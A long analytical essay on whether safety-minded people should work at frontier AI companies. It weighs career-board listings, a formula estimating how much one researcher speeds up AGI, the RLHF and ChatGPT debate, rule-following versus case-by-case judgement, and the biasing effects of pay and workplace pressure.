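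Another commenter, Elizabeth, asked what the listing achieved. She argued that anyone capable of important safety work at OpenAI would surely have heard of the company already, so the listing would mainly influence people who were unsure, because 80,000 Hours' good reputation would make OpenAI look better. She may have underrated one benefit, which is that the listing can help people who already know OpenAI see which of its many vacancies are worth considering.

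Owen Cotton-Barratt also expected many readers to take a listing as an endorsement, and suggested dividing the board into one section only for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to stand behind and another for any job that might do good. Another commenter, Habryka, preferred much blunter warnings, and drafted one that compared working at OpenAI to joining a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm it causes. Barnes changed the board's disclaimers within two days of Raemon's post, but later that month a reader complained that she couldn't find them.

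Raemon and Barnes both accepted that some people should take safety jobs at OpenAI, but they disagreed about whether an adviser who knows only the job description can pick out those jobs for thousands of strangers. This lack of information is a serious problem for anyone giving case-by-case advice on a large scale, and for applicants, who often know little more than the adviser does.

The board's decisions about which AI jobs to list now matter more. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), about 88 percent of the board's users since its 2025 change of strategy have clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI. The board includes only jobs above a certain level of expected impact, to show which options 80,000 Hours considers best. By listing a job, 80,000 Hours therefore recommends it, even if it doesn't recommend the employer. Similar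 boards have also continued to list jobs at OpenAI. In August 2026, for example, effective altruism's *Opportunities Board*, which gets most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and another careers organisation, carried a safety research post there.

### Should timelines count at all?

Some people reject case-by-case weighing because they think it overemphasizes timelines. In *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, 307th argued that the downsides of worried people staying out of AI far outweigh the value of the slight delay. Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that many of those downsides were real, but wanted people to weigh them against the benefits in each case.

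He gave the example of someone who joins OpenAI to argue for safety while doing as little as possible to speed up AI. After a while, that person should ask what they are actually working on, whether they are arguing for what they meant to argue for, and whether social pressure is changing their views. Byrnes also judges his own research case by case, publishing some results and withholding others. If he has an idea that people are bound to discover before they can build AGI, he may keep it to himself until someone else publishes it, then discuss it freely. He finds these decisions stressful and never knows whether they were right, but he considers this approach "far superior to blanket policies".

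307th replied that most people would do far more good if they stopped thinking about timelines and asked only how to reduce the risk from AI. Byrnes found this confused, since he cares about timelines because he thinks they affect the risk. If a choice brings AGI slightly closer and does a lot of good, an honest comparison will favour it anyway. Other choices bring AGI much closer for almost no benefit, and people who ignore timelines on principle won't notice them. 307th answered that the essay took no position on how valuable a delay would be, because the downsides of staying out were too great on almost any view.

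Byrnes has the better argument. 307th's proposal is itself a blanket policy, since it means ignoring one effect in every case. 307th doesn't follow it consistently either. In another comment, 307th wrote that at least some OpenAI researchers should start thinking deeply about alignment instead of capabilities, partly because OpenAI was likely to advance capabilities significantly. The proposal makes more sense as advice to people who exaggerate small harms, a habit 307th thinks is paralysing the field.

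People also need to ask Byrnes's questions more than once, because a job's effects can change while its title stays the same. In October 2026 Wiblin urged staff at AI companies to check whether events had overtaken their projects. His post, listed in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), told them to move immediately if their current project wasn't their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors) or to stop it from ending in disaster. For some people that may mean leaving the company. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page for OpenAI staff, gives the example of Jade Leung, who once led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also mentions current employees who raised concerns about OpenAI's political activities and obtained commitments from the company.

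## How much can one person or project speed up AI?

Anyone who judges a job by its effects needs a rough idea of how much sooner it would bring about AGI. In the 80,000 Hours survey, Expert 10 says that one engineer or researcher usually makes little difference, and that benefits such as career capital can easily outweigh the harm. Expert 9 thinks the best people matter far more than that. Neither gives a number, but three quantities are enough for a rough estimate.

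### A formula for one person

A person speeds up AI progress by a fraction of roughly

e × s × (1 − r)

Here s is the person's share of all the labour in frontier AI research, with someone twice as productive as the average researcher counting as two people. Replaceability, r, is 0 if nobody else would do the work and 1 if someone equally good would. The remaining quantity, e, is how strongly progress responds to labour. If e were 1, 10 percent more researchers would make progress 10 percent faster. The real figure is probably much lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and share a limited number of chips.

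Two guesses from forum discussions imply a value for e. One is that 10 percent more people doing capabilities work would speed it up by about 3 percent. If speed is proportional to labour raised to the power e, this makes e about 0.3, because 1.10^0.3 is about 1.03. The guess is almost certainly by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, since another user credits the writer with the early work on human feedback.

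The other guess comes from 307th, who thinks AGI would take 5 to 10 percent longer to arrive if a fifth of capabilities researchers left. A field at 80 percent of its old size would then work at about 91 to 95 percent of its old speed, so e would be between about 0.2 and 0.4.

That agreement is weak evidence because both writers were arguing that people exaggerate small accelerations and gave the same two reasons, diminishing returns and the importance of computing power.

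A thought experiment from another forum discussion suggests that e is higher for some kinds of labour. A commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter would expect this company to progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If e were 0.3, a tenfold slowdown in everyone's thinking would only halve the rate of progress, which seems far too small an effect. Adding more people of the same kind probably speeds up progress less than making the existing people faster or better, so 0.3 may be about right for an average new employee but too low for an exceptional one.

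### What the formula gives

Expert 8 in the survey gives a starting point for s. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would make the field 1/6,000 larger. Expert 8 thinks the benefits of having a safety-minded person in the field are likely to be much greater than that.

An average researcher in a field of 6,000 speeds up progress by 0.3/6,000, or 0.005 percent, if e is 0.3 and nobody would replace her. If AGI is five years away and she works towards it the whole time, it arrives about two hours sooner. The table gives the same calculation for other cases. All these figures are illustrative, and the value of 50 for an outstanding researcher is invented.

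| Who joins a field of 6,000 for five years | AGI arrives sooner by, if nobody would replace them | If others would do nine-tenths of the same work |
|---|---|---|
| One average researcher | About 2 hours | About 13 minutes |
| One researcher 50 times as productive | 4 to 5 days | About 11 hours |
| 1,000 average researchers | About 12 weeks | About 9 days |

The thousand researchers together achieve slightly less than a thousand times what one does, because each new person adds less than the one before.

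By the same arithmetic, a field of 6,000 would need about 2,500 more average researchers to bring AGI six months closer if it were otherwise five years away. Expert 11 advises anyone who has a stroke of genius with that effect to keep it from their employer, but few people will ever have such an idea.

307th guesses that OpenAI's withdrawal from AI research would delay AGI by a small but real amount. If OpenAI had a third of the field's labour and all those people stopped, the formula would lengthen five years to a little over five years and seven months. This leaves out OpenAI's chips, which another company could buy.

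### How far to trust these numbers

The 6,000 is a poor measure of the relevant field because many NeurIPS papers have little to do with training large models. One commenter who favours caution nevertheless thinks most doctoral students in machine learning don't meaningfully advance capabilities, because a better general model soon makes their work obsolete. That happened to much of the research on training small networks for particular language tasks. If only 1,500 people had been doing work that mattered for AGI, each would have brought it forward by nearly nine hours on average. The industry has also grown since 2021, and in a field of 20,000 the average would be about 40 minutes.

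Productivity varies for reasons that have little to do with talent. A researcher at a rich company can run a large experiment on good software in an afternoon, while an equally clever student might wait weeks for a few chips. Another forum commenter suggests counting "research points" instead of hours for this reason. Someone who moves from a university to a frontier AI company may therefore have a much larger s as soon as they arrive. But whoever else took the job would get the same chips and software, so r rises too. A company can't easily replace the part of a person's output that comes from unusual ability.

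Replaceability also depends on what happens to the other applicants. If the graduate from the earlier example accepts the job on the training team, the runner-up will probably look for work at another AI company and may take a job that someone else would have had. This continues until somebody leaves the field or a company employs one more person than it had planned. If budgets fix the number of jobs, the field gains only the difference in ability between the graduate and the person who ends up outside it. If companies hire every good applicant they can find, it gains a whole researcher. Applicants for ordinary jobs are probably closer to the first situation, but r could be well below 1 for someone with a rare skill. (Whether being replaceable excuses anyone is a separate question.)

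The two-hour estimate also depends on how long she stays. A researcher who leaves after one year has contributed about 26 minutes, unless people keep using what she made. A method that everyone adopts can have a larger effect than its inventor's working hours suggest.

This is why headcount is misleading for work on AGI bottlenecks. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* suggests that a better way to measure a project's effect, at least when progress is exponential, is by estimating how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. If, as in the earlier example, what companies can train doubles every year, a technique that lets them all train 1 percent more speeds up the field by about five days. If a team of ten invents it, each member contributes about half a day, several times what an average researcher contributes in five years.

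The graduate's team hopes to halve the cost of training. That would speed up AI by a whole year if every company could use the method and nobody else would have found it, but neither is likely. If only her employer can use it, the field gains much less. If a competitor would have found the same method three months later, her team's lead lasts only three months, apart from whatever people built with the savings in the meantime. She could still personally speed up AI by hours or days rather than minutes, so the job deserves more scrutiny than the two-hour figure would justify.

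### When AI does some of the research

These estimates treat research labour as human, but companies increasingly use AI to develop the next AI. The share of the work that AI does can overstate its effect on productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that if AI writes 90 percent of a company's code, its engineers are less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that is worth very little. With e at 0.3, a twofold gain would speed up progress by only 23 percent, while the tenfold gain that the 90 percent figure might suggest would double its speed.

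A reader of Redwood Research's blog thinks the share of work done by AI is a nearly useless measure, because a company with AI does different work from a company without it. The reader prefers to ask how much faster the staff would have to work, or how many more staff the company would need, to achieve the same results without AI. Even those measures are imperfect, because faster staff without AI would still write less code, since writing it by hand would still take more effort, and would spend the time on other things. Company figures on how much code or research AI produces therefore can't simply replace the labour term in the formula.

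How AI changes an individual's share depends on how people use it. If it makes every researcher twice as productive, nobody's share changes. If it works independently and does as much as all the people combined, each person's share halves. But someone who improves the AI can raise the output of everyone who uses it. An engineer who made all 6,000 researchers 1 percent more productive would contribute as much as 60 extra people, and would bring AGI five or six days closer over five years.

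AI may also change e. AI systems that do research need chips that a company could otherwise use for experiments and training, so it may gain less from running more of these systems than from hiring people. But AI can work faster than people, and the thought experiment about the slow-thinking company suggests that speed matters more than the number of researchers.

Each improvement in AI may also help produce the next one. In the earlier example of steady exponential growth, compounding didn't make a small early step more important, but it would if the step made later research faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration from the ordinary feedback in most technologies, where people use today's products to make tomorrow's. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI systems are enough to keep speeding up progress even if companies add no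 people and no training compute. Whether that happens depends on elasticities such as e, which measure how strongly one thing responds to another. Full automation of AI research wouldn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because progress could still slow down as the remaining problems get harder.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition as a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

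As a simplified example of how this could affect one person's contribution, suppose each cycle multiplies the previous cycle's gain by the reproduction number, and there are ten cycles before AGI. With a reproduction number of 0.5, the total gain is about twice the original improvement. At 0.9 it is six and a half times as large, and at 1.1 it is sixteen times as large. With a reproduction number of 1.1, an average researcher's two hours would become roughly a day and a half if all of her effect came in the first cycle. That is still small, but a discovery worth a week would become worth nearly four months.

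Nobody can infer the reproduction number from the pace of progress alone. According to the paper, the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be fast even when it hasn't. Researchers would have to measure the feedback itself, including how much of each improvement carries over into the next system and how long each cycle takes. Until they do, someone who works on AI that does research should treat the formula's answer as a low estimate.

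### The dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT

RLHF is the real project whose effect on the speed of AI progress has been argued most closely. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano explains why he worked on it and why he still stands by that decision. He argues that safety research contributes little to capabilities overall, because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed anything up, and extra researchers bring diminishing returns. He doesn't, however, think progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

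He also thinks RLHF itself mattered little to AI companies' profits at the time. Imitation learning, in which developers train a model to copy examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. By the time RLHF became more important, other people would have developed it anyway.

Conjecture replies in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that markets become efficient only when informed people compete hard. Before ChatGPT, few machine learning researchers worked at the cutting edge, and they faced little commercial pressure. An idea that seems obvious to an alignment researcher could have gone unused for a while, so r may have been lower than Christiano assumed.

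In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by setting off a race between Microsoft and Google, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano objected that ChatGPT had impressed people mainly because they hadn't realised how good language models already were, and that a later product, probably GPT-4, would have surprised them instead. He thought it more reasonable to ask how much investment had been brought forward and by how long.

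He also thought that the critic's way of assigning credit would produce an impossible total if applied to every cause. ChatGPT was only one influence on AI investment, along with OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, earlier models and much else. If each had an effect as large as the critic claimed for ChatGPT, together they might account for far more variation in investment than there actually was.

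The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, and that in any year it might be 50 percent higher or lower depending on the market and on which products succeeded. The critic attributed about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to products. ChatGPT would have to explain between 8 and 20 percent of the products' part to be worth $10 billion, which the critic found plausible for the biggest AI product in years. Christiano conceded in the critic's favour that the effects' variances have to add up, rather than the effects themselves, and that a variance is the square of a typical effect. If investment typically varied by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each have moved it by $10 billion.

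Once Christiano saw how broadly the critic was counting investment, he accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2 to 5 percent. He estimated that this increase would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only one year. Including other effects, he thought OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic put it at eight to sixteen weeks.

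Part of the gap came from a guess that the new money was three to five times as likely as other AI investment to go towards AGI, which would turn Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten. The rest came from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much fiercer. Neither of them had data on how investment affects when AGI arrives. Another commenter thought the investment totals were much too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together, since four companies spending $50 billion each could each employ about 55,000 people on AI. An extra $10 billion would then have been a 20 percent increase, so either ChatGPT mattered more than Christiano allowed or the $10 billion was too high too.

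Even Christiano's lowest figure, one week, is about 80 times what the formula gives for an average researcher over five years. Many people made ChatGPT, but by the same formula a team of 20 average researchers would have brought AGI forward by less than two days over that period. A successful product can also attract money and competitors, which a headcount doesn't measure.

The same is true of people who raise money. If 2 to 5 percent more investment brings AGI one or two weeks closer, each extra percent brings it about three days closer. Given the critic's range for total investment, someone who raised an extra $1 billion in 2023 that wouldn't otherwise have gone into AI would have brought AGI half a day to two days closer. That supports Expert 1's warning about fundraising jobs. Most fundraisers have a smaller effect, though, because an investor who turns down one AI company may well put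 the money into another.

### Who would have done it instead?

Christiano and the critic also disagreed about r. Christiano believed that ChatGPT came from a team led by John Schulman, an OpenAI researcher who specialised in reinforcement learning. He thought Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3's success and developed RLHF, or something equally good, even if Christiano hadn't worked on it. The critic objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and might not have worked on RLHF either if someone had convinced him that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted that, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

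The critic wanted to see RLHF teams at companies that Christiano hadn't influenced. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Looking for independent teams is a good test of replaceability more generally. If the likely replacement shares the applicant's worries and listens to the same advice, r is high for one applicant acting alone but lower for a norm that both would follow. Careers advisers therefore shouldn't just add up individual estimates when deciding what to recommend.

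People also disagreed about what Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, showed about the alternatives to RLHF. Sydney behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that its behaviour made it commercially unviable, which would mean that RLHF had mattered a lot. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that some earlier models without RLHF hadn't. The critic offered to bet that more imitation learning alone wouldn't fix the problem.

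Some of ChatGPT's effect may have had little to do with any training method. One commenter gave most of the credit to the free, convenient chat window, though another who had tried an earlier model found ChatGPT much better at conversation. The writer who guessed the 3 percent figure, probably Christiano, blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot much earlier and used it for research with almost no publicity, even though it expected demonstrations to help it raise money. If the release caused most of the harm, OpenAI's managers could have prevented much more of it than a researcher could have by refusing to work on RLHF.

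### Can researchers predict the side effects of their work?

The critic claims to have warned people for two years before ChatGPT that RLHF would make AI easier to sell. By the critic's account, Christiano thought a large effect was unlikely, because capabilities researchers would already have been working on RLHF if it were that valuable. The critic admits they may be misremembering this. If this account is right, at least one person predicted the externality, and an expert on the method dismissed the warning for a reason that sounded sensible.

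Christiano admits he misjudged the benefits. He expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results with fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger than he expected. He considers this the best argument that his early work achieved little, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that worked better on small models. So even someone who can estimate a project's harm may be badly wrong about when it will bring benefits.

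Safety research as a whole would probably have a small effect, according to the source of the 3 percent guess. If a tenth of all researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would speed up AI by less than 1 percent. In a field of 6,000, those 600 people would together bring AGI forward by less than 18 days over five years, or under 45 minutes each.

Even if the average is 45 minutes, one project could have a very large effect. If AGI was ten years away when OpenAI released ChatGPT, 1 percent of that time would be about five weeks. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is below that, but the critic's estimate for RLHF's share alone, at least four to eight weeks, would take up most of the five weeks or exceed them. Their disagreement about this one project therefore affects how worried safety researchers should be in general.

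Some people expected interpretability to be another such project, but the Hyena example is weak evidence for that. The writer who made the 3 percent guess thinks AI companies already have more clever ideas than they can use, and have consistently underrated simply spending more on larger models. The same writer thinks safety-minded people did speed up AI significantly when they helped OpenAI train GPT-3, but that they knew at the time it would be a major capabilities advance. If so, a person's aim is a fairly good guide to how much their work will speed up AI, and the projects to worry about most are those meant to make models more capable.

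Supporters of a stricter standard want researchers to measure capability externalities instead of guessing. One supporter proposes checking whether a safety method also improves general abilities. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a common measure for image-recognition systems because systems that do well on it tend to do well on many other tasks. Training a system to resist deliberately misleading images tends to lower its ImageNet accuracy, so such training has no capability externality by this test.

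The test can also help people divide a mixed project. "Truthfulness" could mean that a model has correct beliefs, that it expresses the right amount of confidence, or that it reports what it believes. Making its beliefs more accurate is capabilities work, but a researcher can study confidence and reporting without doing that. This answers part of Expert 8's complaint that the line is too blurred to use.

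But the test would probably have missed most of what happened with RLHF. A safety method can turn a model into a product that pays for the next one without making the model more intelligent. Christiano had seen comparisons in which a model with RLHF did only modestly better than a similar model trained on examples. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that average scores on ordinary tests are a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave when thousands of people try to make it misbehave, which is what matters to a company worried about its reputation. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of launching.

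The defender of the stricter test accepts that safer systems sell better but thinks this effect is very small compared with direct capabilities work. ChatGPT is a reason not to assume this. The writer of the 3 percent guess thinks a rule against every externality would give up too much. A project that produces 10 units of safety progress and 1 unit of capabilities progress has a worse ratio than one that produces 1 unit of safety and none of capabilities, but it may well do more good. Projects should be compared by their safety progress minus their acceleration, with the acceleration weighted by how much harm each unit does. In this example, the larger project is better unless a unit of capabilities does more than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good.

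## When does a fixed rule beat personal judgement?

People usually weigh the good and harm of a job when they already have an offer, and they have to guess at nearly every quantity. If they misjudge jobs often enough, they would do better to follow a fixed rule, even one that forbids some good jobs. Philosophers and economists studied this problem long before anyone raised it about jobs in AI.

### Why follow a rule that is sometimes wrong?

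The philosopher R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person works out which action would have the best consequences for everyone, with full information and no bias. Hare imagined an archangel who could always do this. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned earlier, such as keeping promises. Real people need these principles because they are short of time and information and easily persuade themselves that the convenient action is right. Hare thought they should do their critical thinking in quiet moments, mainly to choose their principles, and otherwise save it for cases where principles conflict or the situation is very unusual.

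On this view, the graduate who might join the training team should decide what she thinks of capabilities work before she applies anywhere. If she decides against it, she should be suspicious of any clever argument she later finds for accepting an offer. She has good reason to reconsider if she learns something new about the job, but usually not if she has only found a new way to weigh what she already knew. 80,000 Hours is similarly wary of the argument that a slightly harmful job is worth taking for the good it will allow later, because people can use such arguments to justify unethical actions. But it thinks a rule against ever doing harm as part of a plan to do more good is too dogmatic.

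Hare's principles are aids for people who can't reliably calculate consequences. Rules have a more basic role in the form of rule consequentialism that Brad Hooker defends in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). In his theory, an act is wrong if it breaks the set of rules that would have the best expected consequences when internalized by the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation. People who internalize a rule feel guilty when they break it and expect others to keep it. Hooker counts the time and effort of teaching rules against them, so the best set can't be very long or complicated.

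The standard objection comes from J. J. C. Smart, who in 1956 accused people with views like this of superstitious "rule-worship". Smart saw no reason to keep a rule meant to produce good results when someone knows that breaking it would produce better ones. Hooker replies that his theory doesn't start from a commitment to do as much good as possible, so he isn't contradicting himself when he keeps a rule even though breaking it would do more good. He accepts the theory because he thinks it fits and explains people's considered moral convictions better than its rivals. His rules also include one that lets people break the others to prevent a disaster.

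That reply won't satisfy the many people in the AI debate who do want to do as much good as possible. They can answer Smart more simply that an applicant hardly ever knows her case is an exception, because many applicants who believe the same about theirs are wrong. The disaster rule doesn't help much, since one person could cite it to refuse every AI job and another to join whichever company seems most likely to prevent a catastrophe.

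Under Hooker's theory, whether a career rule is good depends on what thousands of applicants would do with it. "Join only a trustworthy company" may be excellent advice for a sceptical expert but a bad rule if most applicants trust whoever makes them an offer. The theory fits imperfectly in practice, though, because it assumes that nearly everyone accepts the rules. If every AI researcher refused capabilities work, progress would more or less stop. A norm that only a worried minority follows will achieve much less, and people should judge it by that smaller effect.

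Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, compared the effort the two approaches take in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers decide in advance what it requires, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what it required. Rules take more work to write, since somebody has to study the problem first, but standards take more work to use, since every driver has to work out what is reasonable and every court has to decide it again. Rules are therefore more worthwhile for situations that come up often in much the same form.

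Suppose a careers adviser needs 400 hours to study one kind of job and write a rule for it, after which each applicant needs an hour to check that their offer is of that kind. If applicants would otherwise spend 20 hours each on their own research, the rule saves time overall once at least 22 of them use it. It may also improve their decisions, because many would otherwise skip the research and guess. Security jobs at frontier AI companies are probably common and similar enough for this to work, but invitations to lead a new research institute are not.

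### How often can a judge be wrong?

A small model shows how reliable someone's judgement has to be. Suppose a fraction q of job offers would do more good than harm, and each of these is worth B. The rest do net harm of H each. A judge, meaning anyone who decides case by case, accepts a fraction a of the good offers and a fraction f of the bad ones. On average, each offer is then worth

q × a × B − (1 − q) × f × H

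Refusing every offer is worth zero, if B and H measure the difference from whatever the person would otherwise do. Case-by-case judgement therefore beats refusing everything when

q × a × B > (1 − q) × f × H

Suppose 30 of 100 job offers are good, and someone judging case by case accepts 27 of those. If a bad job does as much harm as a good job does good, they can accept up to 26 of the 70 bad offers and still do more good than harm, so f, the share of bad offers accepted, must stay below about 39 percent. If a bad job does five times as much harm, they can accept only five bad offers, and f must stay below about 8 percent.

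The result depends just as much on q. If half of all offers were good, f could reach 90 percent in the first case and 18 percent in the second. So two people can agree about how good applicants' judgement is and still favour different norms, because one thinks good jobs are more common or bad ones less harmful.

A rule can also list exceptions. Suppose a rule permits only security jobs and clearly defined safety jobs, and people who follow it accept half of the good offers and 5 percent of the bad ones. The table compares this rule with someone who judges each offer individually and accepts 90 percent of the good offers and 20 percent of the bad ones. It shows the total value each approach produces from 100 offers, 30 of them good. All the numbers are invented.

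| Harm of a bad job, if a good job is worth 1 | Refuse everything | Rule with listed exceptions | Judge each offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.5 | 13 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −43 |

Someone who judges case by case accepts many more of the good jobs than someone who follows the rule, but also four times as many bad ones. Judging case by case is therefore better only if a bad job does less than about 1.14 times as much harm as a good job does good. Following the rule is better than refusing every job as long as that ratio is below about 4.3.

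Every bad job in the model is equally harmful, so the model overstates the value of judgement if the worst jobs are also the most tempting. Suppose 60 of the 70 bad offers do harm of 1 and the other ten do harm of 5. A judge who accepts 14 bad offers at random will accept about two of the worst ten, and the 100 offers will be worth 5 in total. If the judge instead accepts six of the worst ten and eight of the others, f is still 20 percent, but the total falls to −11. This could easily happen in AI, since a company has good reason to pay most for the people who speed up its research most.

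### When one mistake is enough

Sometimes one person's mistake decides the outcome for everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed such cases in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose ten researchers have each discovered the same way to make training much cheaper. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but each researcher, after thinking carefully, has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. Any one of them can publish, so the most optimistic researcher decides for all ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

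Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should discuss the decision, defer to the group, or correct their own estimate because they are probably the most optimistic. Auction bidders should make a similar correction, because the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. In the example, the chance of publication would fall to about 26 percent if publishing required two people's approval, and to about 1 in 7,000 if it required six. These figures exaggerate the benefit if the ten read the same forums and tend to make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the chance of publication would be 10 percent however many had to agree.

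The curse is a strong reason for strict rules about publishing methods, releasing models and founding companies, because one person or small group can do each of these alone. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, suggests an example on the podcast Manifold. He thinks it would probably have been better if Elon Musk had done nothing about AI instead of helping to found OpenAI, but that entrepreneurs find it very hard to accept doing nothing as the answer to a problem. He also describes a series of companies that each took AGI more seriously than the last and claimed to care more about safety. He thinks the claim was true in many measurable ways, but that taking AGI more seriously also made each company better at advancing it.

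The simple acceptance model is a better guide for an ordinary job, because one engineer who wrongly accepts an offer adds a little to a large field, and others can still refuse. But the arithmetic of the curse does apply to a single person over a career. Someone with an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly accepting each of ten bad offers has a 65 percent chance of accepting at least one. She can still quit, whereas a researcher can't take back a published method.

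Vetoes have the reverse problem. If any one of ten people can block a good project, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly doing so, the project has a 65 percent chance of being blocked. A norm that lets any worried colleague stop a project would therefore prevent a lot of useful work.

### What pay and colleagues do to judgement

Nobody seems to have measured f for people with offers from AI companies. There is good evidence that they face strong incentives, but much less evidence of how far those incentives change their beliefs.

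Pay is the most obvious influence on judgement. According to 80,000 Hours, frontier AI companies often pay technical staff so much that some find it hard to leave, and often reward them for staying longer, at least for the first few years. Some employees stay longer than they think they should, a problem known as "golden handcuffs". In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Shares may affect judgement more than salary does, because they lose value if the public or the government decides the company is dangerous.

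OpenAI also used shares to enforce agreements that barred departing staff from criticising it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement and reported that it lasted for life and forbade former employees even to admit that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI abandoned the practice in 2024 after a public outcry. The agreement restricted what former employees said and may not have changed what they believed, but it could still have raised f for applicants, who heard less criticism from the people who knew the company best.

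Colleagues can apply pressure too. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees circulated a letter calling for the board to resign. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi relays an account by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who didn't sign and says there was pressure to do so. Aschenbrenner agreed that the board should go but objected that the letter didn't call for an independent replacement. OpenAI later fired him, so he isn't a neutral witness.

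Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety there were "increasingly marginalized". He had worried about the company's changing culture before the dispute over Altman, though he said he had no behind-the-scenes access. If he is right, a newcomer worried about safety would have found fewer influential colleagues who shared her concern, and those who remained would have had less reason to speak up.

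Expert 1 in the 80,000 Hours survey says that people at companies doing capabilities work tend to have, or to develop, the view that alignment will be fairly easy. The expert guesses that motivated reasoning and social conformity explain a significant part of this. But the companies may also attract people who already held that view, and people who disagree may leave. Each of these explanations would produce the same difference in opinion between staff and the rest of the field. It is value drift only if an individual's views change, and even then the person might have heard a good argument.

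Expert 4 imagines someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn about machine learning, makes friends among AI researchers, comes to admire what the systems can do, and drifts towards thinking that AI risk is exaggerated. The expert wouldn't be surprised to hear of this happening, but doesn't claim to know of a real case. The expert would still tend to favour taking a capabilities job to learn, provided the person takes precautions against drift. Those precautions matter when someone is weighing a particular offer.

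Expert 1 also warns that a researcher whose beliefs don't change can still get comfortable in a capabilities job, keep getting promoted, and never start the safety work that was the reason for taking the job. This is another reason to reduce B for a job taken as a step towards a better one.

80,000 Hours thinks someone's views are unlikely to reverse completely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. It adds that colleagues sometimes have good arguments and can improve a newcomer's beliefs. Hubinger's public warning from inside Anthropic shows that senior staff can stay worried, though not how many do.

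Critics of the companies cite Ngo as someone who saw this distortion from inside. In the Manifold interview, though, he says OpenAI gave him "a lot of intellectual freedom". He was the company's futurist, a role Altman had wanted someone to fill, and he says many of the standard pressures to do certain kinds of research didn't apply to him. That implies his colleagues did feel them, but he doesn't say how strong they were or whether they changed anyone's mind.

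Ngo's own views seem to have moved in the opposite direction from those of the person in Expert 4's story. He had worked at OpenAI since 2021. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reports that when he resigned, he told colleagues that unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. He had also gradually realised how hard it was to help make AGI "go well" from there. So at least one person became more sceptical after about three years there. But people who become more sceptical are more likely to leave and explain why than people who drift the other way, who have no reason to announce it.

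### Evidence from outside AI

Stronger evidence of self-serving judgement comes from experiments unrelated to AI. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the documents from a traffic accident lawsuit. One student played the injured motorcyclist, who wanted $100,000, and the other played the driver. They tried to agree on a settlement and predicted what a real judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. The students playing the motorcyclist predicted larger awards than their opponents, although everyone had read the same documents.

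The experimenters also varied when the students learned their roles. Of the pairs who knew their roles before reading, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of those who learned them afterwards. This suggests that the students interpreted the evidence in their own favour as they read it. In later work by some of the same researchers, telling people about the bias didn't help much, but getting them to list the weaknesses of their own case did.

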